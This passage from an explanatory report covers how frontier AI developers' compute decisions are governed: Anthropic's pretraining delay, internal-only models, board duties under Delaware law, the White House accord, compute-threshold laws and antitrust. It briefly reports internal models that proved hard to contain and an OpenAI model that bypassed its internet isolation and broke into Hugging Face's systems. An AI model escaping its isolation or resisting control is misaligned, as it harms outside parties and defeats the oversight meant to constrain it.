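Three years later, Anthropic made a different kind of commitment, about when to use compute. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

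The waiting period addresses a feedback loop in which a stronger model speeds up the research that produces its successor, so each generation can arrive sooner than the last. Two weeks give the company time to test a model before relying on it for this research. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

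Postponing one training run while the research around it continues appears to do very little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay to pretraining in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later. A likely reason is that the chips can run experiments during the delay, and the postponed run can then use the results. Final runs took only a tenth of research compute in OpenAI's 2024 budget. The delay could still have been worthwhile, because six weeks of security work could reduce the danger even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

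Nobody outside Anthropic required the delay, and until a court or legislature acts, each developer decides for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as a first step towards the legislation he proposes. A court might one day order something similar. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 California nonprofits asked one to bar five groups of developers from developing or deploying more capable systems.

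The same managers, or a board that disagreed with them, could reverse the decision. Anthropic's position has already changed quickly once. In late October Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not do any pacing on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators, but within five weeks it was doing more. The policy could shift away from caution just as quickly, for instance if a competitor pulls ahead.

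Suppliers cannot order Anthropic to start training, but their contracts affect how long it can afford to wait. Its commitments for the next 12 months total $70.7 billion, or about $8 billion every six weeks. A delay may cost little if the chips move from pretraining to serving paying customers, but a much longer delay would threaten Anthropic's revenue targets and its ability to pay its bills if customers left for newer models elsewhere.

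Anthropic's delay is still better than OpenAI's pledge, because Amodei put his name to it and its terms are specific enough for someone to check whether a run starts before January. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. They may be able to see whether the company keeps its word, but Amodei's announcement gives them no power to enforce the delay.

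### Keeping the strongest models inside

Firms must also decide whether to use compute to serve a finished model to the public at all. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

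A company's decision about whether to release a model also determines how it uses its chips. If it releases a popular model, much of its compute goes to answering customers. If it keeps the model internal, it can serve customers with an older model and run many copies of the new one for its own researchers, so more of the strongest model's work goes toward building the next model.

The argument for holding a model back is that outsiders cannot misuse it, and that a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A model that is hard to control may do damage from inside the company, where it has access to code and computing clusters. Holding models back would also leave outsiders knowing less about what AI can do, and give the company an advantage that no competitor or government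 could easily measure. OpenAI said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but that it would wait only 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic's researchers may therefore be using a model to build its successor while most customers are still waiting for it. Customers can object to a higher price or worse service by going to a competitor. Neither they nor anyone else the successor will affect has this remedy against the internal use of a model they may not know exists.

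## Whether company boards answer for compute decisions

Managers who keep a model inside the company, or who give safety research fewer chips, answer first to a board of directors. Under American corporate law, the board runs the company or chooses the people who do. It can demand any internal figure, overrule the chief executive's compute decisions and appoint a new chief executive. But a board can approve a bad decision, or never hear of it. Who can then hold the directors to account depends on state law and on who elects them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most.

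### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of a Delaware company owe it and its shareholders two main duties. One, the duty of care, requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The legislature responded the next year by letting companies write into their charters that directors need not pay damages for careless decisions, and nearly every large company has done so.

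The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and no charter can excuse them from damages for breaching it. A decision about chips can breach this duty when one person has an interest in both the company giving them up and the one receiving them. Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk in Delaware soon after the news that he had redirected Tesla's chips to X. They alleged that he had diverted staff and resources to his own AI company.

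When directors have no such conflict, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision would serve the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. The usual justification is that judges know less about business than directors do, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few risks.

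Directors can also breach the duty of loyalty by doing nothing. Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued, and in a 1996 ruling a Delaware judge wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to its attention. The state's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they never try to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

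Shareholders almost never won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had made, laid off more than a third of its staff and needed a rescue investment. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

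A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that controlling dangerous models is less central to its business than clean factories were to Blue Bell's. If the board received no reports on the subject, its directors would be exposed to liability. But *Marchand* requires only that a board make an effort to stay informed, and leaves it almost free to decide how to respond.

### Why a lawsuit over safety compute would probably fail

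Suppose a publicly listed AI developer incorporated in Delaware has 100,000 chips and divides them roughly as Anthropic appears to have done in mid-2026, with about 4,400 used for safety research. Its chief executive moves 3,400 of the safety chips to capabilities research to catch up with a competitor. The board hears a presentation, asks questions and approves the move.

Only a shareholder can sue the directors for breach of duty. Directors do not owe these duties to the public, so a person who fears the company's next model cannot sue them. The shareholder must normally bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board ordinarily decides whether to pursue it. To sue without the board's approval, the shareholder must show that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially,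 for example because they gained personally from the decision or are likely to be liable for it. Many derivative suits end at this point, before any witness testifies.

The shareholder also needs evidence before filing. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, and the Blue Bell plaintiffs used this right to get the minutes their case relied on. In 2025 the legislature narrowed the right mostly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers sent to directors. Shareholders would usually be unable to get a spreadsheet showing which team has which chips if no one had sent it to the board.

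If the case got further, the business judgment rule would probably defeat the main claim. The directors had no personal interest, they discussed the proposal, and keeping up with a competitor is an ordinary business reason. The judge would not consider whether 1,000 chips are enough for safety research. The shareholder might reply that the directors were careless because they never asked the head of safety what the team would have to drop. But the shareholder would have to show gross negligence, and even then the company's charter would almost certainly rule out damages.

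An oversight claim under *Caremark* would be little more likely to succeed, because this board had a reporting system and used it. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the oversight duty to decisions about how much risk a company should take, rather than whether it obeys the law. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, including the oversight claims. In 2022 a Delaware court also dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into customers' systems. The SolarWinds board had gone more than two years without a briefing on cybersecurity, but the shareholders could not show that it had let the company break the law or had acted in bad faith.

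Finally, the company must have suffered a loss. Cutting safety research may well be profitable for years, and much of any harm it causes may fall on people outside the company. The shareholder would have a plausible claim for damages only after an accident serious enough to cost the company money as well.

The case would be much stronger if a statute or court order required the safety work, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Facebook's directors faced trial in 2025 over claims that they had let the company violate a Federal Trade Commission privacy order, and they settled for $190 million. It would also help if minutes showed that safety staff had warned the board of a particular danger and the board had done nothing. As things stand, directors who discuss and approve a cut in safety compute face less legal risk than directors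 who never ask about safety.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations. Such a company's charter names a public purpose, and its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose, according to its prospectus, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

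Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term value, but they run into legal trouble if they openly put the public first. In a 2010 case, a Delaware court refused to let the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, defend its community-service culture at the expense of eBay, a minority shareholder. Directors of a public benefit corporation could say openly that they had given 20,000 chips to safety research because the world needed it, even though shareholders would earn less.

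The form does much more to protect such a decision than to require it. Delaware law considers a director to have balanced the interests properly if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. The directors who moved the 3,400 chips could meet that standard by recording that a safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence.

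The statute also limits who may enforce the balance. People with an interest in the public purpose have no claim against the directors. Shareholders can sue only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI is unlisted and was seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, in Axios. At that valuation, a 2% stake is worth $28 billion. Anthropic filed in October to list its shares, and a listing would lower its threshold to $2 million. A small pension fund could hold that much and might care about safety, but it would be suing as an investor.

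Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report on their public purpose at least every two years. They only have to send the report to shareholders, and no outsider has to check it. A company can also drop its public benefit status. xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, did so in 2024.

### Who chooses the directors

Since courts rarely second-guess boards, the more practical question is who can replace them.

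| Company | Who can choose a majority of the board | Source of that power | Public benefit corporation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Special right to appoint directors | Yes |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T shares | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Slightly over half of votes | No |
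| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | About 79% of votes before the merger with xAI | No |

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. Zuckerberg therefore controls Meta with roughly an eighth of its shares. Meta's outside investors have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, and Zuckerberg has voted them down. He could replace directors who objected to his moving Meta's chips from one use to another. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies and some others bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from bringing derivative suits.

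OpenAI began as a nonprofit and turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to challenge the change in court after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

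These conditions go further than anything in Delaware's general corporate law. If moving chips away from safety research counts as a safety decision, OpenAI's directors cannot justify it on grounds of profit. But the company would decide first whether it counts, and the committee's best-known power is over releases, not research compute. The foundation's directors were also largely supervising themselves, since all but one of them sat on the company's board at the time of the change.

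Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove most of the directors. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy.

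On paper, the trust could appoint directors who would dismiss Anthropic's chief executive over a compute decision, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would presumably take part through their Class E shares, which will carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust exists for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors, so humanity, which they are supposed to benefit, cannot dismiss them.

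### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI had a six-member nonprofit board, and investors could not vote any of its members out. On 17 November, four of the six used the board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

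Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied the computing power that OpenAI used to train its models. Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised the new team the resources it would need. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

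The directors had acted within their legal powers, but they had no way to keep the staff and the compute in place afterwards. If they had held out, they might have ended up governing a company with few researchers, while most of its former staff carried on the same work on Microsoft's chips. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

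OpenAI's directors gave the staff and the public almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, and a dismissal backed by clear evidence might have held. The episode therefore does not show that no board can dismiss a popular chief executive. Nor was it a direct test of a board that wanted to slow development down. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

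The dispute was partly about what the board was told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board that can miss a product launch could easily miss a transfer of chips between two research teams.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a joint industry promise about boards. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord is about a page long and commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

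1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
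4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. It also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers covers how a company divides its compute, so a developer could cut safety research to a handful of chips and still comply, provided its controls on existing models kept working.

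Signatories defended the accord mainly as a beginning. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Dario Amodei also called it a start. Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied that safety and innovation conflict, arguing that safety is how a company earns trust. Trump argued that models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse them. The companies could also begin at once, while Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation.

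Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that each company that promised to supervise itself remains free to define the scope and scale of that oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

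Avani Desai (2026) makes the narrower criticism in *Schellman CEO* that the accord never defines who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

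Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Leading developers already had controls like those the accord describes, but these did not always work. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, recalls that an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had disregarded internal security warnings months before that breach. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But if the chief executive controls the votes that elect the committee, as at Meta, its members have reason to hesitate.

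The accord may affect shareholder lawsuits in a way its signatories did not advertise. A committee that receives audit reports makes it harder for a shareholder to claim that the board had no reporting system. But the reports and minutes also record warnings that shareholders may be able to inspect. If an auditor reported a dangerous failure and the committee did nothing, shareholders would have much better evidence for an oversight claim than most plaintiffs do.

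### What listed companies have to disclose

Securities law gives outsiders more reliable information than the accord does, but it serves investors. A listed company must publish audited annual accounts and interim reports, describe its main risks, explain its large spending commitments and tell shareholders how the board oversees risk. A company that sells new shares files a prospectus and is liable to investors for serious errors in it, even unintentional ones. The most reliable figures on Anthropic's compute bill became public because of these rules.

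Much of this disclosure depends on materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important. A $100 billion chip contract is clearly material. The share of chips used for safety research may not be, since it can be a small part of the budget, and no rule requires companies to report it separately. Meta and Alphabet report total research and development spending in their accounts, but not how much compute went to safety, capabilities or advertising systems.

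Silence on the subject is usually lawful too. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company violates the main anti-fraud rule by leaving something out only if the omission makes one of its statements misleading. A listed developer that gave a fiftieth of its compute to safety could be in serious trouble if it had told investors it gave a fifth, but would probably be safe if it had never mentioned a figure.

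Warnings in a prospectus can protect the company. Anthropic's prospectus, according to reports of a leaked version, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that would struggle to claim later that the company hid the danger. People who never bought shares get the same warning but have no claim against anyone. OpenAI does not yet have to publish such disclosures. Altman said in September that it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may spare its managers some pressure from the stock market, but it also postpones the disclosure that a listing would require.

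### Putting the five questions to boards

If someone must explain a compute decision, the directors are easy to identify and have legal duties, whereas OpenAI's 20% pledge assigned responsibility to no such people. But the directors may never have voted on the decision, since senior managers usually divide the compute. A Delaware court ruled in 2023 that these managers also have a duty of oversight, so a shareholder could name them in a suit but would face most of the same obstacles.

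Managers answer to the board, and directors answer to whoever can replace them. At Microsoft, no one holds a majority of votes, so directors answer to a large body of shareholders who seldom act together. At Meta, directors answer to the chief executive they are supposed to judge, because he chooses them.

In practice, a board reads what managers prepare, though it can ask for any figure the company has. Shareholders see even less. The accord's audits could give directors a second source of information, but an audit of safety controls would not show how the company allocated its chips.

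Directors can lose their seats, but they are unlikely to have to pay damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. The board can itself dismiss the chief executive, which is a severe sanction in law, but the events of 2023 suggest that this works only if the staff and the suppliers of compute accept the decision.

*Does the forum represent those affected?* Shareholders do not represent the workers a new model replaces or the strangers it injures, except by chance. Under their companies' charters, directors of OpenAI and Anthropic must consider these people, who have no vote and no right to sue over how directors balance competing interests. They can sue the company itself under other laws for some harms after they happen, as plaintiffs in a California class action are trying to do against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

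OpenAI is a partial exception, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can ask whether it is meeting the conditions they set and sue if it is not. Both are elected, but only by voters in their own states, and the conditions apply only to OpenAI.

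## Laws on large training runs and on market power over compute

OpenAI accepted conditions from two attorneys general because it was restructuring a charity. Other developers have no such agreement, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to any developer whose training runs are large enough. Competition law applies to developers, cloud companies and chip makers of every size. It can stop a few companies from shutting others out of the market for compute, and also from agreeing to slow AI development.

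### How to tell whether a law covers a training run

These laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, American legislators took the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order, but its threshold remains in use.

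A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

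6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 20% above the American threshold and 12 times the European one. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the EU's law but below the one in the two state laws.

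If the developer runs 100,000 H100s at 40% of top speed, the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The training run passes the European threshold on the third day and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days.

A developer can't avoid these laws' compute thresholds by splitting one model's training into stages. The EU adds up all the compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute for generating training data and for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. California also counts later fine-tuning. But neither counts experiments that never feed into the finished model, and experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

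### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
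| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of these, though the developer can argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which is useful when better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally capable models. The developer of any such model must test it, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

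The two state laws require less, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and decide whether to use a new model internally. They must also publish a report with each new model. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and started the planning for a public computing cluster.

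California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on compute providers. CSIS found that across the states, the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act before it was signed, but Illinois legislators kept a similar requirement in SB 315, which they passed in 2026.

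The fines differ greatly in their effect. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, a fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue. A European fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

### The EU's first months of enforcement

The European AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

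The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It already had a serious case to consider, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Asked about such incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents. Euronews reported on the same problem a month later in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

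The office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A regulator that learns of a breach from the company's blog is unlikely to notice a change in how the company uses its chips.

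### The rest of the company's chips

None of the three laws limits how much compute a company may use or governs how it divides its chips among uses. The 100,000 chips in the example need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves the developer 11 months of the year to use them for experiments, safety research or customers. If it moves 3,400 chips from safety research to capabilities research, its duties under these laws stay the same.

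The largest developers pass the threshold much faster. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips in December 2025. If Anthropic had used them all for one training run at 40% of top speed, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. The threshold is a reasonable way to identify the companies that need watching, and it exempts small developers and most universities from the paperwork. But it doesn't restrict how a company above it uses additional compute.

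Biden's order came somewhat closer to covering all AI compute, because its reporting rule for large clusters would have given the government their locations and computing power, though not the share used for each purpose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent rule.

California's law gives voluntary promises about compute some legal force, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework, the attorney general could have sued when the Superalignment team did not get the promised compute. However, the law does not require such promises, and a company can drop one by publishing a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

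SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU's law mainly covers models put on the European market, so it may not reach a model that only the company's own researchers use. A developer could then use far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that speeds up its research, and have few obligations to the AI Office until it releases that model or a successor.

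### Why Congress has not passed a law

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the main disagreement is over what would happen to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too strict.

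In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It borrows the 10²⁶ threshold and most of the duties from the state laws, and adds fines of up to $1 million per day of violation. Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months and give it unredacted documents.

In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's bill the most. The clause would probably also prevent states from regulating how developers divide compute between safety and capabilities research, since that is a decision about development. The draft has no rule of its own on that division, so no American government could have one during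 those three years unless Congress acted again.

People who want a single federal standard argue that a company can't reasonably make one model comply with 50 sets of rules, and that the cost of trying would help China. Those who want to keep the state laws answer that Congress has produced nothing to replace them, and that states can test rules that Congress may later adopt. The argument about 50 sets of rules is weaker for frontier developers than it sounds, because the California and New York laws are so similar, but it would be stronger if more states passed stricter laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft bill the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower limits on state laws and stronger federal powers.

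In September, Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*.

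On 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord at the White House, the Democrat Mark Warner tried the same shortcut with his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security.

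Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal law had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Brian Schatz, one of the bill's sponsors, asked whether companies preparing record stock market listings would put safety above their share price.

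Cruz had a point about process, since unanimous consent skips the hearings and amendments that a bill creating a new regulator would normally go through. But Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating a bipartisan bill, said the same day that no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto such a standard.

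Even Senator Mark Warner's bill would have regulated compute only indirectly. Its review comes before release, but a developer could run a new model internally for months before planning to release anything. Until Congress acts, federal review before release is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration over the standards for judging a model's danger, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, describes as opaque.

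### Competition law and the owners of compute

Governments can use competition law (called antitrust law in the US) to deal with concentrated ownership of compute without waiting for an AI law. Authorities can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition and sue a company that uses unfair methods to gain or keep a monopoly. Courts can order the company to change its contracts or, in rare cases, to break itself up.

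In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue and certain rights to be consulted, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute, and more expensive for the developers in them to switch suppliers. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

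Britain's competition authority looked at several of the same partnerships but took no action against any of them. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Merger law was designed for companies that buy other companies, so a cloud company that supplies a developer's chips, owns some of its shares and can delay its next delivery may have great power over the developer without triggering a merger review.

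The FTC is also investigating Microsoft more broadly. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the commission was questioning Microsoft's competitors about whether the company illegally monopolises parts of business computing, including through its cloud and AI products. The questions covered software licences and the bundling of AI with products such as Windows and Office.

Such a case could change who gets customers, but American courts seldom force a company to supply a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court stressed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with. Google can therefore generally put its own models first when chips are scarce, unless a contract requires otherwise. A successful antitrust case would also spread compute among more companies without changing what they use it for. Ten developers with 100,000 chips each might compete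 harder and spend less on safety than one developer with a million.

### Can companies agree to slow down?

Developers often say they can't slow down alone because a competitor would overtake them. They could agree to slow down together, but the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements among competitors to restrict output much like price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they were reasonable. A promise by five developers to limit the compute they use for training could be compared to such an agreement.

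Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed on a safety standard, such as a test every model must pass, rather than on how fast to improve their products.

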